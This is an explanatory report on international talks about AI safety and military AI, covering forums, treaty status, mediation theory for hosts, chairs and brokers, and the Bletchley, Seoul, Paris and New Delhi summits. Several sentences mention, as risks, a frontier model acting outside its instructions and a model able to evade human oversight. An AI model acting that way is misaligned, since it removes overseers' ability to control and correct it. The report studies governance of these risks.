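# Hosting and brokering international talks on AI safety and military AI

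## The forums, the blocs and the problem they face

Governments discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in about a dozen international forums, which differ in membership, subject and legal weight. Britain hosted the first in a series of AI summits in 2023, and other countries have hosted the later ones. The Netherlands began a separate series on military AI the same year. Several United Nations (UN) bodies also discuss AI, and a treaty conference in Geneva deals with autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up their own AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

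Those two states are home to most of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nearly every other government in these forums is trying to shape a technology it does not make.

No treaty in force deals specifically with the safety of frontier AI or the military use of AI, though the general laws of war apply to any weapon, whatever software it runs. The closest candidate, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, has not entered into force. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its text, reproduced in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025), excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. On weapons, the Geneva conference closed on 21 November 2026 with a two-year plan to draft an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons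 regulation* (Anews, 2026) reported that it remains undecided whether the instrument will be binding.

### Why rivals might want an arrangement

An arrangement, meaning any standing or repeated way for states to deal with AI together, has to offer something to governments that distrust each other. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the US view of what talks could offer before he left for Shenzhen in November 2026, where Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were to meet for the third time that year. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences over AI, but thought talks could prevent misunderstandings, spread good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a direct line for warnings about serious incidents.

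Accidents are the simplest case for such talks. A frontier model that acts outside its instructions can do damage through networks that cross borders, so the country harmed may not be the one whose company built the model. Methods for catching such faults are also fairly safe to share, because a test that exposes a dangerous fault does not by itself make anybody's model more capable. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that the subjects Bessent outlined for the new dialogue included evaluating models before release. Sharing detailed test results is riskier, because they reveal how advanced a model is, which rivals and their intelligence services want to know.

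Misuse by third parties, such as criminals or armed groups, threatens both governments because models developed in one country can be used in the other. Microsoft has offered R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to its cloud customers, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times noted in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). If one country's developers leave out a safeguard, people in the other country can use the unguarded model, and a group that wants help with a cyberattack will look for the model with the weakest protection. Both governments therefore have an interest in preventing misuse, but a government that expects the harm to fall mainly on its rival has less reason to act.

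Mistaken escalation is the danger specific to armed rivals. For example, an AI system aboard one side's ship might misread a radar return and fire, or a program built to probe networks might stray into the other side's power grid. The victim sees an attack, cannot tell whether an officer ordered it or software failed, and may have only minutes to decide how to respond. If its own defences also run on AI, they may retaliate before any official has asked what happened. An incident channel, an agreed line on which one government can warn or question another, helps the victim find out whether the attack was intended. A rule that people must approve major military action slows retaliation.

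Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met on 19 November, they agreed on something close to that second rule, which would limit what armed forces may do. In a looser version from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, a statement that could fit almost any policy. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts.

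### Why agreement is hard

Governments are negotiating over AI systems that private companies control. The US government can promise China that American models will go through certain tests before release only if it can get Anthropic or OpenAI to run those tests, whether by law, contract or persuasion. Most hosts of international meetings have even less influence over the companies and can do little more than invite them, unless the companies need access to the host's market.

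Breaches are also hard to detect. A uranium enrichment plant needs special equipment, whereas a company can train a frontier model on the same kinds of chips, in the same kinds of buildings, that serve ordinary commercial computing. The finished model is a set of files, which anyone with access can copy. Breaches are even harder to detect in weapons. A software update can turn a drone that waits for an operator's command into one that chooses its own targets, and an inspector who examines the airframe will find no difference.

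A country that holds back its AI development also risks falling behind. Global Times cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as showing that the best American and Chinese models began trading places in performance rankings in early 2025, and that in March 2026 the leading American model was 2.7 per cent ahead in the Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes between competing answers. With so narrow a margin, a pause of a few months by one side could reverse the order. The ratings reflect users' preferences at one moment and don't measure danger or military value, but governments still behave as if they were in a close race. Washington stepped up its efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology only days before the Shenzhen meeting, as NDTV reported in *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

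A little game theory shows how these obstacles combine. Take as zero the outcome in which both sides press ahead. Let B be the value to a state of restraint by both sides, A its loss if it alone holds back, and T its gain if it alone presses ahead. If the state thinks that its rival will comply with probability p, then restraint promises pB − (1 − p)A, while pressing ahead promises pT. Restraint is the better choice only when

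p > A / (A + B − T).

With A = 3, B = 2 and T = 1, the state must be more than 75 per cent sure of its rival. If T is as large as B, no degree of trust is enough, and restraint needs a penalty or benefits that depend on future good behaviour. Nobody can put real numbers to these variables, but the model shows different ways that talks can help. Better means of checking raise p, a shared estimate of the danger raises B, and a smaller commitment lowers A. The effect on A may explain why Washington and Beijing could agree on a line for warnings while their dispute over chips went on, because giving a warning concedes much less than accepting a limit on what a country may build.

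### Roles, talks and texts

The *host* of a meeting is the state that provides the venue, sends the invitations and usually pays. The *chair* is the person or state that runs the proceedings by arranging the agenda, issuing drafts and declaring agreement. One government often does both. A *broker* is a third party that carries messages, drafts compromises or offers inducements to help others agree. *Good offices* are a more limited service, in which a third party brings rivals together without proposing terms. A state that lends a villa and passes on an invitation is offering good offices, but it becomes a broker if it suggests wording.

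A *bloc* is a group of states that usually align on technology and security, here chiefly the United States and its partners, and China and its partners. These alignments do not always predict the positions states take. In Geneva, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a plan for binding rules on autonomous weapons, while around 100 countries supported it, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

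A *middle power* is a state with diplomatic or technological weight that is neither the United States nor China. Most hosts and would-be brokers are middle powers, but they also have their own demands. Before the Geneva conference, for example, Brazil and Mexico joined five other states in proposing treaty negotiations. Taking a side makes it harder for a state to present itself as a broker in the same negotiation.

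Diplomats call *official talks* between governments Track 1. *Unofficial talks*, or Track 2, bring together experts who have no authority to commit their states. This lets the experts explore an idea that no minister would yet defend in public, but it also means they cannot promise that anyone will act on it. Track 1.5 mixes the two, often with officials who attend in a private capacity.

Official talks can produce a *political declaration*, which states endorse without taking on a legal duty, or a *legally binding instrument*, a treaty or protocol that creates duties under international law for the states that join it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains how states join a treaty, using the Council of Europe's AI convention as an example. A state that signs shows support and must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it becomes a full party only when it ratifies,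 which may require a vote in parliament or new domestic law. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union, so the convention was not yet in force.

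Non-binding texts can later become part of binding law. The convention's drafters took their definition of an AI system from one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, had revised in November 2023. They also drew on the declaration from the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) cites both sources. A host who secures only a declaration may therefore have supplied wording for a later treaty, if that treaty's drafters choose to use it.

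Under a *consensus rule*, a decision stands only if no participating state objects, so each state has a veto. The rule governs the Geneva weapons talks, and Human Rights Watch (2026) blames some states' use of it for years of stalemate there. Its defenders can reply that rules on weapons achieve little if the main military powers stay outside them. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt a text by vote over a minority's objections. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution on autonomous weapons. Such a vote shows where most governments stand but does not bind the states that object.

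An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. A drone whose pilot picks each target by remote control is not one, however advanced its software. The term used in the Geneva talks is "lethal autonomous weapon system".

### Three tracks and their forums

International talks on AI safety and military AI cover three areas. Civilian AI safety deals with accidents involving frontier models and their misuse outside the armed forces, and it overlaps with older work on ethics and human rights. These talks mainly involve technology ministries, safety institutes and the companies that develop the models. Military AI in general covers all uses of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to advice for commanders. It brings in defence ministries, which are secretive and seldom welcome outside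 observers. Autonomous weapons are a narrower area with their own lawyers and campaigners, and experts have discussed them for more than a decade.

A weapon is autonomous if it selects the target itself, while a program that recommends targets and leaves the decision to an officer falls under military AI in general. The distinction becomes unclear when the officer has three seconds to approve a recommendation and no means of checking it.

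| Track | Forum | Year | Host or institution | Membership | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | AI Principles | 2019 | OECD | OECD members and other adherents | Recommendation |
| Civilian | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency | UNESCO members | Recommendation |
| Civilian | Hiroshima Process | 2023 | G7 group of large democracies | G7 members | Principles and voluntary code for developers |
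| Civilian | AI summits | From 2023 | Britain, then South Korea, France and India | Invited states and companies | Political declarations |
| Civilian | Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | Council of Europe | 21 signatories, one ratification | Legally binding instrument, not in force |
| Civilian | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | 2025 | UN General Assembly | Independent experts; all UN members | Reports and discussion |
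| Civilian and military | Super Intelligence Dialogue | 2026 | The two governments | United States and China | Talks and a planned incident channel |
| Military | Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | From 2023 | Netherlands, then South Korea and Spain | Invited states | Political declarations |
| Military | Open debate on technology and conflict | 2026 | UN Security Council | 15 members and other speakers | Statements |
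| Weapons | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | 1980; drafting mandate 2026 | UN-backed conference in Geneva | 128 parties | Instrument in preparation, legal nature open |
| Weapons | First Committee resolution | 2026 | UN General Assembly | All UN members | Non-binding resolution |

The only finished treaty among these came from a body that China does not belong to, and China has not signed it. Forums that included both Washington and Beijing have so far produced declarations, debates, resolutions and plans. One treaty is weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with like-minded states trusting each other more from the start.

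Keeping the tracks apart has practical advantages. A technology minister can sign a text on model testing without asking the general staff, and defence officials can discuss targeting without companies in the room. The drawback is that a bank, a hacker and an air force may all use the same frontier model, and a rule agreed in one track will not apply in the others. Some talks now span more than one track. Bessent's plans for the US-China "super intelligence" dialogue, named after the Trump administration's term for AI, covered both model testing and human control. The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 24 November the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued to the Security Council that no weapon, technology or method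 of war should put fighting beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

### The order of the work

A government that wants to set up talks makes early decisions that limit its later ones. It has to decide whether to host, chair or broker, since each role needs different resources and a different kind of trust. If it hosts a summit, it needs a text that the guests will accept and another government willing to host the next one. It also has to choose whom to invite. Allies agree faster, rivals matter more to the outcome, and a coalition of smaller states can start without either great power.

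The next step is to choose a forum. The General Assembly gives every state a seat and a vote. A smaller group outside the UN can move faster on military principles. In a treaty body that works by consensus, any member can block a decision, so negotiators need a way to make progress despite the veto. If the danger is a misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing, the two need a direct channel rather than a large multilateral meeting. Unofficial talks can prepare for any of these, or keep people in contact when ministers have stopped speaking. Once states have made commitments, somebody has to check whether they are keeping them, and somebody has to fund later meetings after the first host has turned to other priorities.

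## Choosing a role: what a host, a chair and a broker can each do

Each role has its own powers, but a government that hosts talks can also broker them, as the United States did in 2000 when President Bill Clinton met the Israeli and Palestinian leaders at Camp David.

### What the host controls

A host uses most of its power before anyone arrives. It picks the city and the date, draws up the guest list and issues the visas. If it invites AI companies, the meeting can discuss how they test their models. Scheduling the meeting shortly before a treaty conference lets ministers settle their instructions, and a fixed closing day puts pressure on leaders who do not want to go home without a result. The host can also set aside rooms where rivals can talk without announcing that they have met.

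A host has less of these powers when an institution runs the meeting. Switzerland, the next host of the AI summits, can choose whom to invite to its summit but not which states attend a UN weapons conference in Geneva. Hosting also gives a government no say over the wording of a text unless it chairs the talks too.

### What the chair controls

*Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) argues that states accept a chair because large negotiations tend to break down without one. It traces the chair's powers to three common failures. When the agenda is overcrowded or keeps shifting, delegates cannot settle anything, so they let the chair manage the agenda. When states hide what they would accept, they can miss a deal that would suit them all, so they let the chair look for one. And because a group of states cannot speak to outsiders all at once, it lets the chair represent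 it.

A chair who manages the agenda can sometimes decide the result by choosing the order of business. Suppose three states vote on which subject an AI meeting should take up. The first prefers model testing, then weapons, then shared research. The second prefers weapons, then research, then testing, and the third prefers research, then testing, then weapons. Testing beats weapons by two votes to one, weapons beat research, and research beats testing, so no subject can beat both of the others. A chair who wants research can put testing against weapons first, then put the winner, testing, against research. A chair who wants testing can start with weapons against research. Tallberg, drawing on theorists of legislatures who describe this kind of cycle, argues that it also threatens international talks.

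Under a consensus rule the chair has no such votes to arrange, so the drafts matter more. Delegations often meet the chair one by one and reveal, in confidence, the least they could accept. The chair can then issue a single negotiating text, one draft that replaces the competing proposals. Suppose two governments are discussing how quickly each must warn the other about a serious AI incident. One publicly asks for a deadline of 12 hours but would accept up to 72. The other publicly asks for 120 hours but could manage 24. Both could therefore accept any deadline from 24 to 72 hours. A chair who knows these limits can propose 48 hours, but one who favours quick warnings can propose 26 and both governments will still agree, without either knowing the range of deadlines that both would have accepted.

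A chair can therefore use the same knowledge to rescue the talks or to steer them towards its own interests, and Tallberg expects chairs to do both. Chairs usually know more than the delegates about what each state wants, and the organisation's permanent staff, the secretariat, give them technical and legal advice. They also know more about their own influence. When a chair negotiates with outsiders on the group's behalf, the group's members cannot easily tell whether a poor result came from a tough opponent or from a chair who did not push. This suggests that a summit chair who takes a draft to the AI companies for comment would have the same freedom to hold back.

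Tallberg's evidence comes mainly from the European Union, whose member governments take turns holding the presidency and chairing most meetings of ministers. Two case studies in *The Power of the Presidency* cover talks that Germany chaired and the French-led conference of 2000 on changing the EU's treaties. Tallberg argues from them that the presidency can help governments reach agreement while also letting the government holding it shape who gains. Tallberg (2009) reaches the same conclusion about EU negotiations generally, but asks how far it applies elsewhere, since the EU is an unusual organisation. There is reason to doubt that it applies to AI summits. An EU government that loses out under one presidency will later hold the office itself and can expect its own advantage, but most states at an AI summit will never chair one, and the United States or China can decline to sign.

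A wary government can look at whether the chair is an outsider with no direct stake or comes from one of the negotiating parties, a distinction Blavoukos and Bourantonis draw. The chairs of the Geneva weapons talks, for instance, are diplomats from member states. Two co-chairs with opposing interests could watch each other, though they may take longer to produce a draft.

### What a broker can do

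Researchers usually call a broker a mediator. Saadia Touval and I. William Zartman distinguished mediators by how far they intervene. A *communicator* only carries messages, a *formulator* also proposes terms, and a *manipulator* offers rewards or threatens penalties. In *Mediating International Crises* (2006), Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues examined much the same activities under the names facilitation, formulation and manipulation.

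None of this research dealt with AI, but the roles carry over fairly easily. A communicator could find out privately what Chinese officials understand by "super intelligence" before American officials build a proposal around the term. A formulator could draft a definition of a serious incident. A manipulator would need something that both governments want, such as advanced chips or access to a large market, and few middle powers have enough of either to influence Washington or Beijing. That is a serious limitation if Touval and Zartman were right that "leverage is the ticket to mediation" (quoted by the political scientist Kydd).

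The styles also seem to produce different results. In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) compared them using the International Crisis Behavior project's data on international crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did the most to make a formal agreement more likely and to calm the crisis. Facilitation did the most to keep tension between the parties lower afterwards. Beardsley and colleagues advised mediators to use a balance of styles.

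The difference probably arises because parties who sign under pressure may lose interest once the pressure stops, whereas parties who have learned what the other side wants keep that knowledge. But crises are not mediated at random. Fey and Ramsay cite a count in which about 30 per cent of crises between 1918 and 1996 had a mediator at some point. A powerful state may choose to apply pressure where it already expects a deal, which could explain some of the apparent effect of manipulation.

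Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets a mediator. In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) combined an earlier set of crisis records with simulated negotiations. In the simulations, mediation made agreement more likely, shortened the crises and left participants more satisfied with the outcome. A manipulative style was more likely than a facilitative one to bring a favourable outcome in managing the crisis, which fits the historical pattern. However, simulations are less realistic, since a volunteer risks much less than a foreign minister.

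For AI talks, the findings probably apply best to a confrontation set off by a military system, where two governments are close to fighting and need to stop. They apply less well to a summit on model testing, because there is no crisis to calm.

### Why a biased mediator may be believed

A party may be more likely to believe a warning from a broker that favours it, although many diplomats think that a broker must be neutral. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate and sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Britain did fight. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, received a similar warning about a ground invasion from Russia, which was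 sympathetic to Serbia. He accepted NATO's terms.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) argues that the difference lay in whose side the messenger was on. Haig admitted that he sympathised with Britain, so he had reason to tell Galtieri that Britain would fight whether or not Haig himself believed it. Russia sympathised with Serbia and did not want to talk it into a needless concession. The Kosovo case is open to dispute, and Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little. He also argues that a neutral mediator would have had the same trouble being believed as Haig did.

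Invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose a state puts the chance that its rival will fight at 40 per cent, and a mediator has information that is right four times out of five. A mediator who wants only peace will say "it will fight" in either case, because a frightened listener makes concessions and concessions make war less likely. The listener knows this, learns nothing from the warning and stays at 40 per cent. A mediator who shares the listener's interests has reason to report honestly. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, its warning raises the estimate to

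(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73,

or 73 per cent, and its assurance that the rival will not fight lowers the estimate to 14 per cent.

In Kydd's full model, one state is content with the status quo and the other may prefer to fight. The contented state proposes a division of whatever is in dispute, and if the rival refuses, they go to war. The contented state does not know how costly war would be for the rival, but the mediator has a clue and can share it. In Kydd's example, the contented state holds 60 per cent of the prize and would win a war with probability 0.4, at a cost to itself of 0.3. It initially believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is willing to fight. The mediator's clue is wrong 40 per cent of the time, so an honest report moves that estimate only to 40 or 60 per cent.

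Even a clue this weak gives the mediator a strong temptation to lie. Suppose the clue suggests that the rival is bluffing. Kydd's formulas and values imply that if the mediator reports this truthfully, the contented state will propose to keep 50 per cent of the prize, and the chance of war will be 20 per cent. If the mediator lies and says the rival is determined, the contented state will propose to keep only about 42 per cent, and the chance of war will fall to about 3 per cent. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore lie, so a listener who understands its motives will ignore it.

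A mediator that sympathizes with the listener has reason to be honest again, because it too dislikes needless concessions. If the mediator would also lose 0.3 from a war, the same formulas imply that it will be honest only if it cares about the contented state's share between 0.78 and about 1.38 times as much as that state does. Above that range, it would hide a real danger to stop that state from conceding anything.

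A mediator that is friendly to one side therefore succeeds by getting that side to give way. Kydd cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that a state challenging the status quo did worse when it was allied with the mediator. He concedes that many of those mediators were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats instead of information.

The mediator also needs information that the parties have not given it. A state that would bluff to its rival would also bluff to a mediator it expected to pass the message on. In Fey and Ramsay's analysis, a mediator with no independent information adds nothing to direct talks, whatever its bias. Kydd suggests that mediators can learn from research, third parties or their own intelligence services, but adds that good mediators are rare. Those who know the rival best have often come to share its views, as Haig had with the British.

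By inference, these models support using brokers with known loyalties to carry some messages in AI talks. An American ally with good sources in Beijing might convince Washington that China would abandon talks on an incident channel over some American demand. The same ally would have little success warning Beijing about American resolve, so a state closer to China would have to deliver that warning. A broker might also serve both sides if its sympathies varied by subject, a possibility Kydd mentions in passing. It might, for example, share Washington's view of model testing and Beijing's view of access to chips.

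### Why bias damages trust

Sometimes each government already believes that the other is determined but doubts that it will keep its word. A state might need to be more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will comply before restraint is worthwhile, but be only 60 per cent sure. If an honest mediator whose information is right four times out of five vouches for the rival, the state's confidence rises to 86 per cent, which is enough to justify restraint. A mediator that vouches for everybody gives the state no new information, so its confidence stays at 60 per cent.

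In *The Honest Broker* (2005), the draft of an article published in 2006, Kydd built a second model around this problem. Two parties decide at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. A trustworthy party likes mutual cooperation at least as much as cheating a partner who cooperates, while an untrustworthy party would rather cheat. The mediator has some evidence about whether each party is trustworthy and privately tells each whether to trust the other.

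When the parties meet only once, a mediator can be honest with both only if it would rather see no cooperation than see either party cheat the other, which Kydd calls being "exploitation averse". A mediator biased towards the first party does not meet this condition. It would be happy for the second party to cooperate while the first cheats, so it always vouches for the first. It could still give the first party an honest opinion of the second, which was enough in the 2003 model, where only one side needed advice, but here both parties need reassurance. A mediator that cares only about securing cooperation does not meet the condition either, and will praise both parties whatever it knows about them.

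In a dispute over territory or power, a mediator's exploitation aversion comes from preferring a moderate settlement to victory by either side. The mediator must also fear conflict less than one might expect, or it will say anything to prevent it. The AI equivalent, again by inference, would be a middle power that fears domination by either Washington or Beijing and would prefer no pause in AI development to a pause that only one of them observed. A government so alarmed by AI that it would welcome even a one-sided pause would make a poor guarantor.

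The prospect of future work can offset some of a mediator's bias. In an extended version of the model, the parties never again hire a mediator who has vouched for a cheat, so a mediator who values future work has reason to be careful. If the bias is large enough, this threat fails. Kydd compares such mediators to private judges at medieval trade fairs, who kept records of merchants accused of breaking their contracts and relied on a reputation for honesty. He suggests that Scandinavian countries, which specialise in mediation, could have a similar incentive. Clinton had much less of one at Camp David, because success would have brought him a huge reward and he could hardly expect another chance on that scale.

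The host of a single AI summit is in a similar position to Clinton. It has put money and prestige into the meeting, it wants a signed text, and another country will host the next summit, so its assurances about what the other side will do deserve some suspicion. A state such as Singapore, if it plans to keep convening unofficial talks among experts, has more to lose from giving a false assurance.

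### The dispute over neutrality

Other researchers disagree about bias, partly because they define it differently. Rauchhaus, using a model similar to Kydd's first one, found that neutral mediators can be believed about a rival's resolve. But Kydd explains that Rauchhaus counts a mediator as neutral if its preferred outcome lies between the two settlements on offer, whereas Kydd's neutral mediator has no preference among settlements. Smith and Stam found that biased mediators are not credible about the parties' relative power, but they did not consider a mediator who both favours one side and regards war as harmful, the type that succeeds in Kydd's first model.

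Kydd reads all three analyses as showing that a mediator who wants peace and does not care about the terms will not be believed. This is awkward for governments that advertise their neutrality, but the models leave out most of what a mediator does. Kydd says that real mediators also make proposals, flatter, threaten and shape the agenda. A neutral state can still carry messages or draft a text, because the parties can judge a draft by reading it, without having to trust its author.

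Other work puts less weight on bias. The working paper *Biased Mediation* presents a model in which the parties first decide whether to accept a mediator. When they are very uncertain about each other, they will accept one that is not too biased, and that mediator promotes peace just as effectively as a neutral one would. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, start from Kydd's first model and look for other reasons to believe a mediator. One is that a democratic government has more reason not to lie, because its press is more likely to expose it. This reason would be weaker in secret talks on military AI, where journalists see little of what a broker tells each side.

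### Matching the role to the obstacle

Before offering to help, a government needs to find out why the rivals have not already agreed. In the incident deadline example, a better draft was enough because the two governments' limits overlapped. If one could accept no more than 24 hours and the other needed at least 72, no deadline would satisfy both. Somebody would have to offer one of them a reason to change its limit, or the two could settle for a smaller agreement, such as a telephone line with no deadline.

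The table sets out which role fits which obstacle. The pairings are inferences from research on other kinds of conflict.

| Obstacle | Role that can remove it | What the role requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Host, or broker as communicator | A place both sides will visit, or access to both capitals | The parties meet but have nothing to decide |
| No text | Chair, or broker as formulator | Private knowledge of each side's limits | The drafter tilts the terms |
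| Doubt that a rival will stand firm | Broker who shares the listener's interests | Independent information about the rival | The other side ignores the broker |
| No trust that a rival will comply | Broker who would rather have no deal than a one-sided one | Evidence about both sides and a reputation to protect | The broker vouches for a cheat |
| No incentive | Broker as manipulator | Rewards or penalties that matter to the parties | The agreement fades when the pressure ends |

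## Hosting a summit and handing it on

The country that hosts an AI summit usually chairs it too, and gives up both roles when the next host takes over. Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the first four summits. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) will host the sixth in 2028. The series has no charter or fixed membership, so each host decides what its summit is for.

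### Bletchley Park and the invitation to China

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted governments to agree that frontier AI was dangerous before they argued about what to do. His AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, focused on misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and on loss of human control over advanced systems. Britain kept the guest list short. The summit brought together 28 countries, including Britain, along with the European Union, the leading AI companies and researchers.

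China's place on that list caused a row in Sunak's party, and Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak replied that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology.

Britain included China in only part of the summit. On the first day, China joined the United States and the other guests in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. On the second, Sunak convened a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China. They agreed that governments should help test advanced models before and after release. This let him get both rivals to endorse a general text while keeping the more sensitive subject of testing among partners.

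In the declaration, all 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together and to meet again, but took on no duty to test, regulate or pause anything. The meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science. Before the meeting closed, Britain had arranged for South Korea to co-host a smaller, largely virtual summit within six months and for France to host the next full one.

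### Seoul and the promises companies made

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the summit's most specific result.

Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. It would explain how it planned to stay below those thresholds, and would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them. It would also publish a safety framework setting all this out before the summit in France.

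The developers controlled the models, so they could make this promise more directly than any government. Zhipu, a Chinese company, also signed, although China had taken part in the ministers' meeting without signing the ministers' statement. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise one that set them too high or ignored them. Some, including Naver and Meta, published frameworks before the French summit opened, while others missed that deadline without formal consequence.

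Governments promised less. The leaders of ten countries and the EU met by video and endorsed a declaration that covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety, so the agenda had already begun to widen. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Their examples included a model that could help a non-state group acquire chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight. They intended to develop this work before the French summit.

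### Paris and the two refusals

France co-hosted a summit with India on 10 and 11 February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. France devoted much of the meeting to the uses of AI, access to it, and its effects on work and the environment. Alongside the main statement, France promoted smaller agreements on specific subjects. The French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counted 91 partners in one of them, including 37 technology companies but only ten countries.

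Dozens of countries signed the Paris AI summit's main statement, which promised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Hallam (2025) observed in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that the co-hosts got China to sign, but not the UK or the US.

The two governments seem to have had different objections. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned delegates in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. Britain wanted more substance. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* quotes a government spokesperson who said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and was too weak on the harder questions of national security. Firmer rules might have satisfied London, but they would probably have made American support even less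 likely. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so the side agreements gave a government that refused the main statement something else to sign.

The Paris summit also left the work from Seoul unfinished. Its main statement noted the companies' voluntary commitments but did not take up the ministers' plan for shared thresholds.

### New Delhi and a text both rivals could sign

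India, the first host from the global South, called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven themes, including skills, science, energy and access to computing. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026).

The New Delhi Declaration, dated 19 February 2026, has the longest list of signatories in the series. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran.

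More countries and organisations joined the New Delhi Declaration after the summit ended. The count rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported, with the addition of Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Colombia is also on the ministry's list but missing from the shorter one in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Keeping a declaration open takes a host almost no effort and helps governments that need more time to consult at home.

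Signing also committed those governments to very little. The declaration's projects include a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a set of tools for trustworthy systems, all of them voluntary. For most of the projects, the signatories merely "take note", a diplomatic formula that acknowledges a document without promising to support it. On security, they agreed that understanding the subject better "remains important" and recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry.

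This wording probably explains why Washington could sign, since nothing in it resembles the regulation Vance had attacked. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because the New Delhi text is vaguer on governance and security than the British government had said it wanted in Paris. Reporters had asked in 2025 whether Britain was following the United States. That would explain its decisions at the two summits, but so would a change of priorities in London.

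| Summit | Host's main aim | Endorsed the main government text | Notable absences | Most specific result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A shared view of frontier AI's dangers | 28 countries and the EU | None among the countries attending | Joint study of the risks; a smaller group's statement on testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China | Sixteen companies' promise to set risk thresholds |
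| Paris, February 2025 | Use of AI, access and sustainability | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, Britain | Coalitions on particular subjects |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had endorsed the Bletchley text | Voluntary platforms and guides |

### Preparing Geneva: the bid, the money and the delegate

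Switzerland began its bid more than two years before its summit. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland* reported that Albert Rösti, the minister whose department covers communications, suggested the idea while attending the Paris meeting. The Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, declared its intention to host in June 2025 and told officials to prepare with India. By January 2026 it had secured the funding but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, 2026). President Guy Parmelin announced there on 19 February that Switzerland would host, with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, present. This sequence shows no formal contest between candidates, and winning over the current host seems to be the main step for a government that wants to host.

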